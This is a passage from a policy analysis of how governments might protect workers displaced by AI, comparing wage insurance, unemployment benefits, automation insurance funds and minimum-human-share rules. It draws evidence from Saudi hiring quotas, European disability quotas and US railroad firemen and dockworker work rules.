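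Leicht and Ball (2026), in *Betting on Humans*, oppose bans on automation, job guarantees and compulsory reviews before layoffs. They cite research by the economist Philippe Aghion and others finding that strict job protection in Europe has reduced innovation and the entry of new firms. They argue that high firing costs make it expensive to try something new and abandon it if it fails. This evidence only partly applies to a minimum human share, which would let a firm dismiss any particular worker as long as people still did enough of the work. But the rule would be stricter in another way, because a European firm can pay severance and then reorganize as it likes, while a firm under a share rule would have to keep people doing the required share of the work or pay a fine.

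### Who pays for protected jobs

Keeping people on the claims office's paperwork costs $48,000 a year for each job. Customers pay this if the office would otherwise have cut its prices, and its owners pay if it would have kept the saving. The clerk gains only $20,000 a year, the difference between the old salary and the pay in the next job.

Higher prices tend to take a larger share of income from poorer households, because they spend more of what they earn. Suppose share rules across the economy raised prices by 2 percent. A household that earns $30,000 and spends all of it would lose $600, or 2 percent of its income. One that earns $200,000 and spends $120,000 would lose $2,400, or 1.2 percent. A progressive income tax would put more of the cost on the richer household.

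How the burden fell between richer and poorer households would depend on which prices rose. So far AI has mostly affected office work, including legal and financial advice, which richer households buy more of. But poorer households also buy insurance, banking and phone services, and many go without professional help because they cannot afford it. In the earlier example, a 40 percent human share kept the price of a unit at $15.60, when AI alone could have supplied it for $6. At the higher price, some people who could afford the service at $6 would go without it.

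It also matters whose jobs the rule protects. A rule that protected the jobs of claims clerks earning $60,000 would take money from some customers who earn half as much, while one that mainly protected cashiers and cleaners might shift money from better-paid customers to lower-paid workers. If firms do not pass on their savings from automation, the argument that the rule hurts consumers is much weaker. The French firms in the Banque de France survey did not expect to cut their prices much, so a rule in France might at first cost owners more than customers.

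### Wage insurance

Wage insurance pays part of the difference when someone who loses a job takes a new one at lower pay. The US has offered it through Trade Adjustment Assistance to workers aged 50 or over who lost their jobs because of international trade. It paid up to half the difference for up to two years. Younger workers received extended unemployment benefits only if they trained.

*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) follows 76,500 people from about 1,000 firms and compares those just old enough to qualify for wage insurance with those just too young. Other rules, such as those for disability insurance, also change at 50, so the paper removes their effect by making the same comparison among workers whose applications the Department of Labor had denied.

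In the two years after losing their jobs, people who qualified for the insurance were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to be working than people just too young to qualify. The difference disappeared after four years. Over those four years, people who qualified earned over $18,000 more, not counting the insurance payments, than the younger group, who earned $68,630 on average. Most of the gain came from finding work sooner. The programme more than paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower spending on unemployment benefits.

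These results are stronger than the average for training, help with job searches or subsidies to employers. Wage insurance's long-run advantage over training is less certain. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021) used data from Virginia and found that wage insurance and the programme's training may eventually lead to similar employment and earnings. Both studies cover a fairly small programme. If AI displaced many people at once, those with wage insurance might simply reach the available jobs before others. But Hyman and colleagues found similar effects in places with high and low unemployment, which suggests that the scheme can work without a booming economy.

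Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, recommends piloting wage insurance and training closely tied to jobs, because both would be useful whether AI displaces workers quickly, slowly or hardly at all. A share rule, by contrast, would do nothing if AI displaced few people and would cost a great deal if AI became very cheap.

### Longer benefits

On 23 October 2026 Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, published a bill to expand unemployment insurance. States now set most of the terms. The *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would require every state to offer at least 26 weeks of benefits and replace at least 75 percent of previous pay, up to a maximum set by the state. That maximum would have to be at least two thirds of the state's average wage. Benefits could last 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5 percent (Blake,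 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*).

People displaced by technology could receive up to 26 further weeks of "transition wages" while they retrain, although Blake also cites a Roll Call report that this support could last up to two years. A separate allowance would cover gig workers and others outside the insurance system. Wyden also wants an excise tax on data centres to help pay for the support, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). The tax would make AI slightly more expensive, but its main purpose is to raise money.

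Some unions support this approach too. *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), from Senator Mark Kelly's office, includes statements from the presidents of the Teamsters and the American Federation of Teachers praising his bill, which combines training, higher benefits and taxes on technology companies.

### An insurance fund for automation

*Labor, Despite AI* (Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues, 2026) models a fund that insures people against losing a job to AI. A 0.74 percent tax on firms' profits and data sales would pay for it. The payout for a fully replaced worker would be about $120,000, but only one in ten such workers would receive it, because it is hard to prove that automation caused a dismissal. The fund would be worth as much to a person entering the labour market as a 0.7 percent rise in consumption. A 0.1 percent tax would achieve more than half of that gain.

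If the claims office kept a saving of $1.44 million as profit, it would pay the fund about $10,700 a year. Its 30 former clerks would together receive $360,000 on average, so most of the money would come from firms that had not dismissed anyone.

The table shows what the three schemes would pay a clerk who lost a $60,000 job, spent six months unemployed and then found work at $40,000. It assumes that wage insurance covers all ages and that the state's maximum does not reduce the benefit, though it could where the average wage is below about $1,300 a week.

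| Support | Payment per clerk over two years | Cost for 30 clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment benefits at 75 percent of pay | $22,500 | $675,000 |
| Wage insurance at half the difference | $15,000 | $450,000 |
| AI insurance fund, on average | $12,000 | $360,000 |
| All three | $49,500 | $1,485,000 |

Each clerk would lose $60,000 in pay over the two years, and the three schemes together would replace most of that on average. They would cost about half of the $2.88 million the office would save over the same period. But nine clerks in ten would get nothing from the fund and would recover only $37,500.

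Chequer and colleagues also expect less unemployment than many people fear. In most of their scenarios for the next 20 years, unemployment stays at 6.3 percent or below, starting from 4.5 percent. Wyden's 52 weeks of benefits would therefore not start in those scenarios, even though many people would be changing occupation. The forecast assumes that AI must keep learning from data that workers produce, which keeps workers valuable. That may be too optimistic, since developers also train models on tasks whose answers a computer can check. The wage data behind the model come from firms that adopted AI in 2021 and 2022, before most current systems existed.

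### Subsidies for junior jobs

Leicht and Ball accept part of the case for keeping human workers. They would start by shifting some taxes from payrolls to AI investment, so that the tax system no longer favours machines, and by measuring AI's effects on jobs much faster. But they doubt this would be enough for young people, whom firms may no longer need in the careers they trained for. They therefore suggest using tax subsidies to keep junior jobs going "by brute force for a while".

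The subsidy would keep firms looking for useful ways to employ beginners, and a government could withdraw it once it became clear whether any existed. Leicht and Ball want to fund it with higher corporate taxes. They reject consumption taxes because these raise prices, as a share rule would.

They name no rate, but where AI is very cheap the subsidy would have to be large. In the claims office, a subsidy of $48,000 a year would be needed to make a junior clerk as cheap as AI for the same paperwork. A smaller subsidy would work where a beginner costs only a little more than AI, or where the firm expects the beginner to become a valuable senior employee.

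In comments reposted with *Betting on Humans*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz warns that firms could fire senior staff to hire subsidized juniors, or relabel existing jobs to qualify. If AI keeps improving, he expects the remaining jobs to be "rather fully fake". Requiring a minimum share of human workers carries the same risk. The diagnosis behind the subsidy is also disputed. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, call it premature to blame AI for the fall in junior hiring, because the occupations most exposed to AI are often those where people began working from home after the pandemic.

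### When support does not arrive

Brazil's 1988 constitution promises workers protection from automation, to be defined by legislation. In October 2025 the country's Supreme Court decided ADO 73, a case about Congress's failure to pass that legislation (Supremo Tribunal Federal, *Ação Direta de Inconstitucionalidade por Omissão 73*, 2025). The Court reasoned that the constitution also protects free enterprise and encourages technological development, so protection from automation cannot mean limits on technological progress. It named training and stronger social safety nets among the possible responses.

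This is close to the position of those who would let firms automate, and it would make a general share rule hard to defend in Brazil. Supporters of such a rule could still argue that it limits how firms use technology, not progress itself. The Court did not consider a share rule, so the question remains open.

The same case illustrates the main objection to this position. In the 37 years since 1988, members of Congress had proposed many bills, but none had become law. The Court unanimously found this failure unconstitutional and gave Congress 24 months, until October 2027, to act.

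The US record is better but still poor. Hyman and colleagues write that unemployment insurance and retraining have often failed to make up for lost livelihoods, and that competition from Chinese imports hurt American workers more than many economists had expected. Congress let Trade Adjustment Assistance lapse for new groups of workers in July 2022, although its wage insurance had more than paid for itself. Most unemployed Americans do not qualify for unemployment benefits, according to the advocacy group NELP, which supports Wyden's bill.

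Wage insurance can also fail to reach the workers it is meant to help. Canada tested a scheme that paid 75 percent of the difference between a worker's old and new pay, but only to people who found a full-time job within 26 weeks, and few did. Germany required people to apply before they started the new job, and few took part.

Wyden's bill is unlikely to pass while Republicans control the Senate, and this Congress ends in January 2027. No legislature has passed a general share rule either, so both policies are still proposals. If it became law, a share rule would have the political advantage of needing no annual budget, so a later government could not weaken it by withholding funds.

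### What payments do not replace

Losing a job does harm that money may not repair. Hyman and colleagues cite studies that link job loss to worse schooling for workers' children and to higher mortality. Many people in such studies probably received little compensation, so the studies cannot show how much of the harm generous payments would have prevented.

Payments do not necessarily rebuild skills either. Hyman and colleagues found that people who qualified for wage insurance changed industry no more often than others, and their new jobs were no better. Supporters had hoped it would help people move into growing industries and learn on the job. Wage insurance also does nothing for graduates who never get a first job, because they have no previous wage to insure.

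A payment from the state also gives people no power over an employer that has stopped needing them. Leicht and Ball share some of this concern. They cite polls in which people prefer working for a living to a basic income, and they fear that badly designed subsidies could leave displaced people passive. They conclude that governments should help new kinds of work appear rather than preserve old ones. If the law keeps a clerk on paperwork that AI does for a fifth of the cost, the clerk may learn little that another employer would want.

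Support works worst if displaced people cannot find other jobs. Wage insurance pays only those who find one, and retraining helps only if there are jobs to train for. In the worst scenario modelled by Chequer and colleagues, AI becomes a perfect substitute for the skills it can automate, and newcomers' exposure to it rises ninefold. Unemployment then reaches 14.8 percent, while wages rise by 93 percent. A government would have plenty of income to tax, but many people would have no work. Monroe (2026), in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, argues that very widespread displacement would need other measures.

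One way to support workers is public employment. A bill by Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland would create temporary, federally backed jobs for the two million long-term unemployed Americans (Brown 2026, *Van Hollen Bill Would Create Federally Backed Jobs For Long-Term Unemployed Workers*). Such jobs would keep people working while leaving firms free to automate, and taxpayers would bear the cost rather than the customers of firms that had to keep a minimum share of human workers.

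## What hiring quotas have done to jobs and firms

Hiring quotas for groups such as citizens or disabled people are the closest available test of a minimum human share rule, because under both, firms can hire more of the protected group, cut back on everyone else, pay the penalty or close. The protected group corresponds to human workers, and the rest of the staff corresponds to AI.

### Saudi Arabia's colour bands

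In 2011 foreigners held about 90 percent of private-sector jobs outside oil in Saudi Arabia, while the official unemployment rate among Saudis in their early twenties was 40 percent. The government had set targets for Saudi employment for decades but rarely enforced them. It also tried to reserve whole trades for Saudis, including taxis and jewellery. *The Quest for Increased Saudization* (Lopesciolo, Muhaj and Pan, 2021) reports that those attempts did not last, partly because the public objected to the higher prices that followed.

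Nitaqat (Arabic for "bands"), which began in June 2011, was much stricter. It covered nearly all private firms with ten or more employees. The labour ministry sorted firms by industry and size, then put each one in a colour band according to the percentage of its staff who were Saudi. These were the bands for construction firms with 50 to 499 employees:

| Band | Saudi share of staff | Consequences |
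|---|---|---|
| Red | Under 2% | No new visas or branches; no visa renewals from November 2011 |
| Yellow | 2% to 6% | Few new visas; no visa renewals from February 2012 |
| Green | 6% to 28% | Faster visas; could recruit foreign staff from red and yellow firms |
| Platinum | 28% or more | Unrestricted new visas |

The line between yellow and green was effectively the quota. The ministry set it so that just over half of the firms in each group started below it. A construction firm with 5 Saudis and 95 foreigners was yellow, and could turn green by hiring two Saudis or dismissing 17 foreigners.

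The sanctions were automatic. Each week the ministry combined social security records for Saudi staff with visa records for foreign staff, and judged each firm on its 13-week average. Most firms could not operate without foreign workers, and the foreign staff of red and yellow firms could move to a compliant firm without their employer's consent. The ministry intended to make it almost impossible for a firm to stay red and stay in business.

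The formula weighted workers differently. A disabled Saudi counted as four employees and a former prisoner as two, up to a limit, while a part-time worker counted as half. A human share rule could similarly give extra weight to trainees, so that firms would have a reason to keep junior staff as well as experienced ones.

### The first 16 months

*Can Hiring Quotas Work?* (Peck, 2017), the main evaluation, uses the ministry's records on 116,873 firms. Its first method relies on a kink in firms' incentives at the quota. Firms above the quota did not have to change anything, while firms below it had to make up their whole shortfall, so the pressure on firms rose steadily from zero the further they were below the quota. Firms just above and just below the quota were otherwise similar, and they could not choose their side because the ministry announced the quotas only when the programme began.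 If hiring or closures also change slope at the quota, the quota is the likely cause.

Firms just below the quota hired about one extra Saudi for every four they needed to meet it, while firms just above it kept their Saudi staff constant. Firms further below the quota were also more likely to close. The estimated increase in closures for each percentage point of shortfall ranges from 7 to 52 points depending on the statistical method, so only the direction of the effect is reliable.

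The effect on closures disappeared among firms that already had at least one Saudi employee, but about three quarters of firms had none. Peck suggests that hiring a first Saudi involved large one-off costs, such as learning how to recruit Saudis.

Her second method, difference-in-differences, compares changes at red and yellow firms with changes at green firms of the same industry and size. It gives totals for July 2011 to October 2012. Peck estimated each row separately, so the rows do not add up exactly.

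| Effect of the quotas | Estimate | 90 percent confidence range |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi jobs at existing firms | +63,000 | −57,000 to +184,000 |
| Foreign jobs at existing firms | −934,000 | −1,143,000 to −724,000 |
| All jobs at existing firms | −948,000 | −1,204,000 to −693,000 |
| Saudi jobs at new firms | +30,000 | +15,000 to +45,000 |
| Foreign jobs at new firms | +72,000 | +23,000 to +121,000 |
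| Extra firms that closed | 11,000 | 9,000 to 12,000 |

The share of firms closing rose from 19 to 28 percent. Peck thinks firms would have created 948,000 more jobs without the quotas. The number of foreign workers in the private sector still grew by 467,000 over the period.

The range for Saudi jobs at existing firms includes zero, so the 63,000 figure is weak evidence on its own, but the bend in hiring at the quota makes a real gain more likely. When Peck compared red and yellow firms with all green firms, instead of only those close to the quota, the estimate rose to 258,000. But green firms with more Saudis than they needed were losing them, probably in part to firms below the quota, so the larger figure counts some people who only changed employer. A human share rule would probably cause similar moves, and a government that counted only hiring at firms below the required share would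 overstate the rule's success.

Under a human share rule, AI would take the place of the foreign workers in the Saudi quota, so if firms responded the same way, they would use less AI and produce less. People would lose jobs at firms that closed, but Peck's estimate of Saudi jobs already allows for this because she counted closed firms as employing nobody. Her results therefore support the claim that a binding minimum share can add jobs for the people it protects. They also suggest that the losses could be large. Including new firms, Saudi Arabia lost about nine foreign jobs for each Saudi job it gained.

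Part of that harm came from the penalty, because a firm that cannot renew its foreign workers' visas shrinks even if it is trying to comply. A fine would not have had this effect. Firms also had little time to adjust, since the full sanctions applied to red firms within 25 weeks of the launch and to yellow firms within 38. Peck expects that fewer firms would have closed if the program had started more slowly.

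### Exporters four years later

Peck's closure figure may be too high. In *Labor Market Nationalization Policies and Exporting Firm Outcomes*, Cortés, Kasoolu and Pan (2021) compared firms below and above the quota over the programme's first year. Among firms that did not export, those below the quota were only about one percentage point more likely to disappear from the ministry's records. Peck studied a larger sample over a period three months longer, but these differences hardly seem enough to explain the gap between the two estimates. A firm could also leave the records without closing, for instance by merging or splitting.

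Cortés and colleagues focused mainly on exporters because customs records show what those firms sold. A year after the launch, exporters below the quota had increased their Saudi staff by about 35 percent and cut their foreign staff by about 15 percent, relative to exporters above it. They had 6 to 7 percent fewer employees in total, but their wage bills were about 9 percent higher because Saudis earned much more than foreign workers. They were also 7 percentage points more likely to have stopped exporting.

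Among firms that kept exporting, the value of exports fell by about 14 percent. This is the best available evidence that the quotas reduced what firms produced, but the estimate is only just distinguishable from zero. Without the platinum firms, it falls to 7 or 8 percent and could be due to chance. The quotas may have hurt exporters more than other firms in one respect, because exporters compete with foreign firms and cannot easily raise prices. In other respects, exporters coped better than firms that sold only at home, whose wage bills rose by about 14 percent.

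These effects were still present in 2015, four years after the launch. Exporters that had started below the quota employed more Saudis than they otherwise would have, by about the same margin as in 2012. The gap in foreign staff had nearly doubled, and the gap in the chance of having stopped exporting had more than doubled. Other policies explain some of this, such as the levy on foreign workers that the government charged firms from 2013.

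Firms mostly complied by hiring low-paid Saudis. The average pay of Saudis at exporters below the quota fell by about 4 percent, and most of the extra hires had no more than a high school education. Cortés writes in *The Costs of Using Quotas to Nationalize the Labor Force*, a summary of the research, that some of these hires may have been "ghost" employees, who are on the payroll but do no work. She and her colleagues could not test for this directly, but they cite a survey in which most employers admitted hiring Saudis just to fill the quota.

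The government responded with a pay requirement. From February 2013 a Saudi employee counted in full toward the quota only if the firm paid at least 3,000 riyals a month (about $800), and an employee paid 1,500 riyals counted as half. A human share rule could use a similar pay floor to stop firms from automating well-paid work and filling the quota with low-paid workers. But a pay floor also makes compliance more expensive, and it does not stop firms from paying people to do nothing.

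Lopesciolo and colleagues followed Nitaqat and related policies until 2017. They found that most of the gains in Saudi employment came in the first phase, when the quotas were loosest, and that costs grew as the ministry tightened them. This fits the earlier result that protected jobs can rise and then fall as the required share goes up. Firms that began with a high share of Saudis reduced that share on average, which suggests that some employers treated the minimum as enough. But the study relies largely on trends and cannot fully separate the effects of the quotas from those of other measures, including a crackdown on visa violations after which 1.4 million migrants left the country.

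### Hiring women for the first time

The Saudi quotas affected whether firms employed women at all, and that effect might outlast the quotas. Saudi law required firms that employed women to give them separate workstations, a private place to rest and pray, and their own entrance. These cost about the same for one woman as for fifty, so a firm that expected to hire only a few had good reason to hire none. In January 2009, 73 percent of private firms with at least five Saudi employees had no Saudi women. Miller, Peck and Seflek, in *Missing Women, Integration Costs, and Big Push Policies*, calculated that chance and the mix of jobs would have left only 43 percent of these firms without any.

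Nitaqat pushed firms below the quota to hire many more Saudis at once, which spread the cost of the new facilities needed to employ women over more people. Among firms that had employed only men, the share with at least one woman rose by 11 percentage points more in firms below the quota than in those above it. Six months after a firm hired its first woman, women made up 26 percent of its new hires, the same as at similar firms that already employed women. Between 2011 and 2015, women's share of Saudi staff in the private sector rose from 10 to 27 percent.

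Miller and colleagues argue that even a temporary quota could have a lasting effect, because firms would keep the facilities they had built. They could not test this while the quota remained in force. They also treat the quota as neutral between men and women, whereas Lopesciolo and colleagues report that a Saudi woman at first counted as two employees. Peck's account of the ministry's formula includes no such bonus. If there was one, it explains some of the increase in women's employment.

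A firm that had automated a whole department might face a similar one-off cost to bring people back, because it would have to find managers and rebuild its training. A temporary human share rule could make firms pay that cost, much as it could restore teams in Banerjee and Wang's model of a regional economy. But once the rule ended, firms would keep only the new staff who were worth their pay. Saudi firms went on hiring women at the rate typical of their industry, which suggests that many of the women were worth theirs. A person who does for $20 what AI does for $4 would probably lose the job as soon as the rule ended.

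### Disability quotas with a levy

Disability quotas usually charge firms a levy for each missing worker, so they are closer than Nitaqat to a minimum human share enforced by fines. In the journal version of their study of Austria's quota, Lalive, Wuellrich and Zweimüller (2013) estimate a gain of 0.04 disabled workers per firm at the threshold, or about one extra job for every 25 firms. That is a 12 percent increase, down from 20 percent in the 2009 draft.

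Hungary imposed a much larger levy. Its quota requires firms above a size threshold to fill at least 5 percent of their jobs with disabled people, and one person working 20 hours a week counts in full. In 2010 the government raised the yearly levy for each missing worker from 174,000 to 964,000 forints (about $840 to $4,600). The new levy was 1.7 times the cost of employing someone half-time on the minimum wage. A firm below its quota could therefore save money by hiring a disabled person on those terms, even if that person produced nothing.

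Krekó and Telegdy (2022), in *The Effects of a Disability Employment Quota*, compared firms just above and just below the 20-employee threshold. Before the increase, the two groups employed similar numbers of disabled people. Afterwards, firms just above the threshold employed 0.24 to 0.29 more disabled workers on average than those just below it. When the government moved the threshold to 25 employees in 2012, the difference disappeared at 20 and appeared at 25, which is strong evidence that the quota caused it.

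Most Hungarian firms subject to the disability quota paid a levy rather than meet it in full. Employers needed about 74,000 disabled workers to avoid the levy and had fewer than 19,500, or 26 percent of the quota. By 2011 the levy was raising revenue equal to 0.24 percent of the country's GDP.

Krekó and Telegdy explain this partly by a shortage of applicants. The quota had less effect in regions with few disabled people, where firms had to search harder. Many disabled people were also already working in subsidized workplaces or would have lost benefits by taking a job. Krekó and Telegdy also suggest that employers may have avoided hiring people to do nothing because it would demoralize other staff. If so, firms may use idle employees less often than a simple cost comparison predicts, although Japan's rented farms show that some firms will pay for work of little value.

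High-wage firms were especially likely to pay the levy, which was the same for every firm and so mattered less to those with large wage bills. Lalive, Wuellrich and Zweimüller found the same pattern in the Austrian data, with strong effects at low-wage firms and weak effects at high-wage firms. A human share rule could have the same weakness, because AI has so far mostly affected office work, which often pays well. Hungary's levy came to about 31 percent of the cost of a full-time employee on the average wage. For a claims clerk who costs $60,000, the same percentage would be $18,600 a year. The claims office saves $48,000 on each position it automates, so it would pay the levy and keep the AI.

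Krekó and Telegdy cite studies that found a positive effect in Japan, a small one in Spain and only a limited one in South Korea.

### Staying below the threshold

Some Hungarian firms avoided the quota by staying small. After the levy went up, unusually many firms had just under 20 employees, which Krekó and Scharle (2021) also observed. The pattern was more common among firms that employed no disabled people.

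Bunching also distorts the estimate of the quota's effect. If the firms least willing to hire disabled people shrink to escape the rule, those left above the threshold look more willing than firms in general. Krekó and Telegdy corrected for this by randomly moving the surplus firms in their data back above the threshold and re-estimating the effect. Under this cautious assumption, the effect fell to 0.16 disabled workers per firm, a little over half the original estimate.

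Peck found no sign that Saudi firms stayed small to avoid the Nitaqat quota. There was no unusual cluster of firms just below ten employees, either when the program began or 15 months later. The smallest firms left the data most often whether or not they met the quota, and the rate for firms below the quota showed no extra jump near ten employees. She cites research showing that firms in Malaysia did stay inefficiently small to avoid ownership rules, so the Saudi result may be an exception.

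AI would make it much easier for firms to keep their headcount low. A Hungarian firm that went from 21 employees to 19 lost the work of two people, but a firm with capable AI could give that work to software and keep growing. A human share rule that exempted firms with few employees would therefore reward firms for automating enough to fall below the threshold. Exempting firms with low sales instead would avoid this, because a firm cannot cut its sales without losing business.

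### How far the evidence applies to AI

The quotas in these studies were small compared with most ideas for a human share rule. Austria's covers one job in 26 and Hungary's one in 20. Full compliance with Nitaqat would have raised the average Saudi share by about 11 percentage points, and Peck estimates that it actually rose by about 4. Requiring people to do 40 percent of the work at firms that had automated nearly all of it would be a far bigger change, and the costs would probably rise faster than the share.

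The cost gap between people and AI may also be wider than the gap between Saudi and foreign workers. When Nitaqat began, the median Saudi in the private sector earned 3.3 times as much as the median foreigner, partly because the two groups did different jobs. In the claims office, a person costs five times as much as AI for the same paperwork. If the AI's price fell from $4 to $1 a claim, a person would cost 20 times as much. Foreign workers did not become cheaper every year, so the Saudi evidence cannot show how firms behave when the cost of complying keeps growing.

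A human share rule would be easier to meet in one respect, because almost anyone could count towards the share. Hungarian firms had to find people with an official certificate of disability, and many Saudi firms had never recruited a Saudi. With the same penalty, fewer firms would have to pay it for lack of eligible workers, although a firm that needed particular skills might still struggle.

A quota for human workers would differ most from Nitaqat in enforcement. Nitaqat worked because the Saudi state already recorded both Saudi and foreign workers and controlled firms' access to foreign workers through visas. AI systems do not need visas, and governments have no register of how much work they do. Counting programs would not help, because one program can do the work of one person or a thousand. Payroll records would show only how many people a firm employed, not what share of the work they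 did.

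## What happened when rules kept workers beside machines

Staffing mandates avoid the problem of measuring how much work a machine does, because an inspector only has to check that a person is present. Governments and unions have imposed such mandates for most of the past century. Unions have also negotiated work rules, which are contract terms that set who does which task and how many people must do it. Some of these rules lasted long enough to reveal their effects on jobs and costs. Most slowed the loss of jobs without preventing it, and they worked best where the extra person still had something useful to do.

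### Firemen without fires

On a steam locomotive, the fireman's main job was to feed the fire, but he also watched the track from the left side of the cab while the engineer watched from the right. Diesel locomotives have no fire to feed, yet US railroads went on employing firemen on them for decades. Presidential Emergency Board No. 208, which President Reagan appointed to investigate the last stage of the dispute over these jobs, traces the history in its *Report to the President* (1985).

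In February 1937 the firemen's union and most railroads agreed that nearly every diesel or electric locomotive would carry a fireman. The promise cost little at the time, since the large railroads had 218 diesels and 43,624 steam locomotives. Six of the nine railroads on the negotiating committee owned no diesels. By 1960 diesels had replaced steam, and the rule covered almost the whole industry. The same could happen with a human share rule. Firms might not resist a 40 percent minimum while most of them were well above it. The minimum would become expensive later, when AI was cheap and many people's jobs depended on the rule.

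The railroads tried to end the rule in 1956 and again in 1959. A commission that President Eisenhower set up concluded in 1962, after 13 months of study, that the rule made the railroads employ thousands of firemen who added nothing to safety or efficiency. The unions rejected its proposals. In August 1963, Congress prohibited a threatened national strike and ordered binding arbitration, which it had never done before in peacetime, according to Time magazine. The arbitrators let the railroads phase out firemen on freight trains and in rail yards, but allowed the union to keep 10 percent of the jobs in each district.

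The railroads cut some 18,000 of about 30,000 firemen's jobs in the two years the award was in force. The award then expired, and the courts ruled that the railroads could not use it to cut any more. Under a 1972 agreement, the railroads had to keep enough firemen to staff passenger trains and to train as engineers. About 5,000 of the jobs remained in 1985, according to the Los Angeles Times article *White House Panel Finds Railroad Firemen's Jobs Are a Thing of the Past*. The White House panel found that firemen's duties had disappeared by 1960 and recommended eliminating the jobs as people left them. The union and the railroads agreed to similar terms that autumn. The rule had therefore kept most of the jobs for a few years after the duties disappeared, and about a sixth of them for 25 years.

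The union argued that the job was needed for safety because a fireman kept watch, made repairs while the train was running and could relieve the engineer in an emergency. Nobody disputed that passenger trains needed a second lookout, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Brotherhood of Locomotive Firemen and Enginemen v. Chicago, B. & Q. R. Co.* (1964). The railroads replied that on freight trains, other crew members could keep watch.

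Every official panel from 1962 onwards agreed with the railroads that freight and yard work did not need firemen. The 1985 board cited those panels rather than accident rates, which would have been better evidence. After a royal commission in Canada reached the same conclusion, the firemen's union agreed to let Canadian railways run freight trains without firemen. By 1985 US railroads also had 20 years' experience of running many freight trains without them, and the board saw no safety reason to keep the job.

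The union's argument about training was stronger. Engineers came from the ranks of firemen, so abolishing the job would remove the first step in an engineer's career. Afrouzi and colleagues make a similar argument for protecting junior office work. But in June 1985 the freight railroad Conrail agreed with the same union to recruit its future engineers from other train staff, so engineers could be trained without keeping a job that had no other purpose.

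### Paying people to give up a rule

Both sides agreed in 1963 that the railroads should not dismiss long-serving firemen all at once. The arbitrators therefore based their award on length of service.

| Fireman's record | What the award provided |
|---|---|
| Two years' service or less | Dismissal with severance pay |
| More than two years, but no work in the past two | Dismissal without severance pay |
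| More than two years, but only part-time earnings | A choice between severance pay and the right to work only in jobs the railroads still had to fill |
| Two to ten years | A fireman's job, or a transfer to comparable work with earnings guaranteed for five years and moving costs paid |
| More than ten years | A job for as long as the fireman wanted it, with some duty to fill required posts first |

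A fireman of 45 with 12 years' service could therefore expect to work until retirement. This is the strongest evidence in favour of the rule, because people who had spent their careers on the railroad did not have to start again elsewhere. The 1962 commission's plan protected jobs less but was still generous. A fireman dismissed after five years would have received 60 percent of past pay for three years, worth almost 22 months' pay. The 26 weeks of benefits at 75 percent in Senator Wyden's current bill are worth four and a half months' pay.

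The award did much less for recent recruits, and nothing for people who would have become firemen later. A rule that protected today's office staff in the same way would not help young people looking for a first job.

West Coast dockworkers gave up their work rules for money. Their contracts had limited the weight of each crane load, required gangs to handle some cargo more than once, and fixed the size of the gangs. In the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), the employers and the union agreed to remove these restrictions. Waterfront Action's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement* quotes the deal's purpose for employers, which was to be "relieved of the use of unnecessary men". In return, employers paid into a fund that protected longshoremen's earnings and gave them a lump sum at retirement.

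The earnings guarantee, based on a 35-hour week, cost the fund little at first because the Vietnam War kept the ports busy. By 1966 the fund had accumulated $13 million, according to FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*. The union voted to distribute most of it as $1,200 bonuses to each of the 10,000 full-time longshoremen. A new agreement then dropped the guarantee, raised wages and benefits, and increased the retirement payment to $13,000, or roughly $130,000 in today's money.

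Nobody had needed the guarantee for five years, which made it easy to trade away. The union gave it up shortly before it would have been most useful, as Oakland was investing in container cranes, which need far fewer workers. By the 1971 negotiations, the union was asking for a full week's work or pay, and the talks made little progress on that point.

Firms that save a lot from automation could afford similar terms. The claims office saves $48,000 a year on each job it automates, so it would recover a $130,000 payment in less than three years. A buyout also lets the firm adopt the cheaper method immediately, whereas under a share rule it loses the saving for as long as the rule lasts. But the longshoremen had the leverage to demand payment because they had restrictions to sell and could close the ports. Office workers whose employers can already automate freely have nothing comparable to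 sell. A minimum human share would give them a restriction to sell if the law let staff waive it in a collective agreement, as California's SB 947 lets unions waive its review requirements.

Dockworkers on the East and Gulf Coasts have so far preferred to keep their restrictions on automation. Their six-year contract of 2025 continues a ban on fully automated terminals, and its effect on jobs and costs will take years to appear.

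### Trucks and Brazilian ore

Competition did more than any commission to end the firemen's rule. The railroads began their campaign in 1956 because they were losing business to other forms of transport, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Brotherhood of Railroad Trainmen v. Akron & BBR Co.* (1967). In 1985 the emergency board gave the same reason for finally ending the rule. The government had deregulated transport, trucks were steadily taking freight from the railroads, and railroad workers lost jobs with every lost customer.

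Work rules at iron ore mines in Minnesota, Michigan and Canada divided jobs so strictly that a machine operator could not change a light bulb or a windshield wiper, because that counted as repair work. Mines therefore had to keep repair workers on hand for even the smallest tasks. Wirtz (2003), in *Mining for Missing Links*, describes research on these rules by James Schmitz, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. Steel industry employers introduced the narrow jobs around 1900 and workers opposed them, but over time both sides changed their minds, and unions came to defend the rules.

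US and Canadian mines could afford these rules because foreign producers could not ship ore cheaply to the steel mills around the Great Lakes. In the early 1980s, steel production around the Atlantic fell by about a third, and Brazilian mines that had lost customers elsewhere began selling to the Great Lakes mills. The US and Canadian mines responded by relaxing the rules and creating broader jobs such as "equipment tender". Their labour productivity, which had shown no trend in the 1970s, roughly doubled in the 1980s.

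Schmitz and Galdon-Sanchez (2002), in *Competitive Pressure and Labor Productivity*, compared regions to test whether competition caused the productivity gains. Steel production around the Pacific hardly fell, and iron ore is expensive to transport relative to its value, so the slump mainly affected mines that supplied the Atlantic region. Most of these mines doubled their labour productivity, while Pacific mines gained little.

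Schmitz attributes most of the productivity gain to the new work rules, because the surviving mines made the same products with much the same equipment and the closure of weak mines explained little. He told Wirtz that it was hard to give an exact figure. In Wirtz (2000), *Tied to steel tracks*, the head of Minnesota's mining association instead credits $1 billion of investment over 15 years. Both could have contributed, but the investment took place over a longer period than the jump in productivity.

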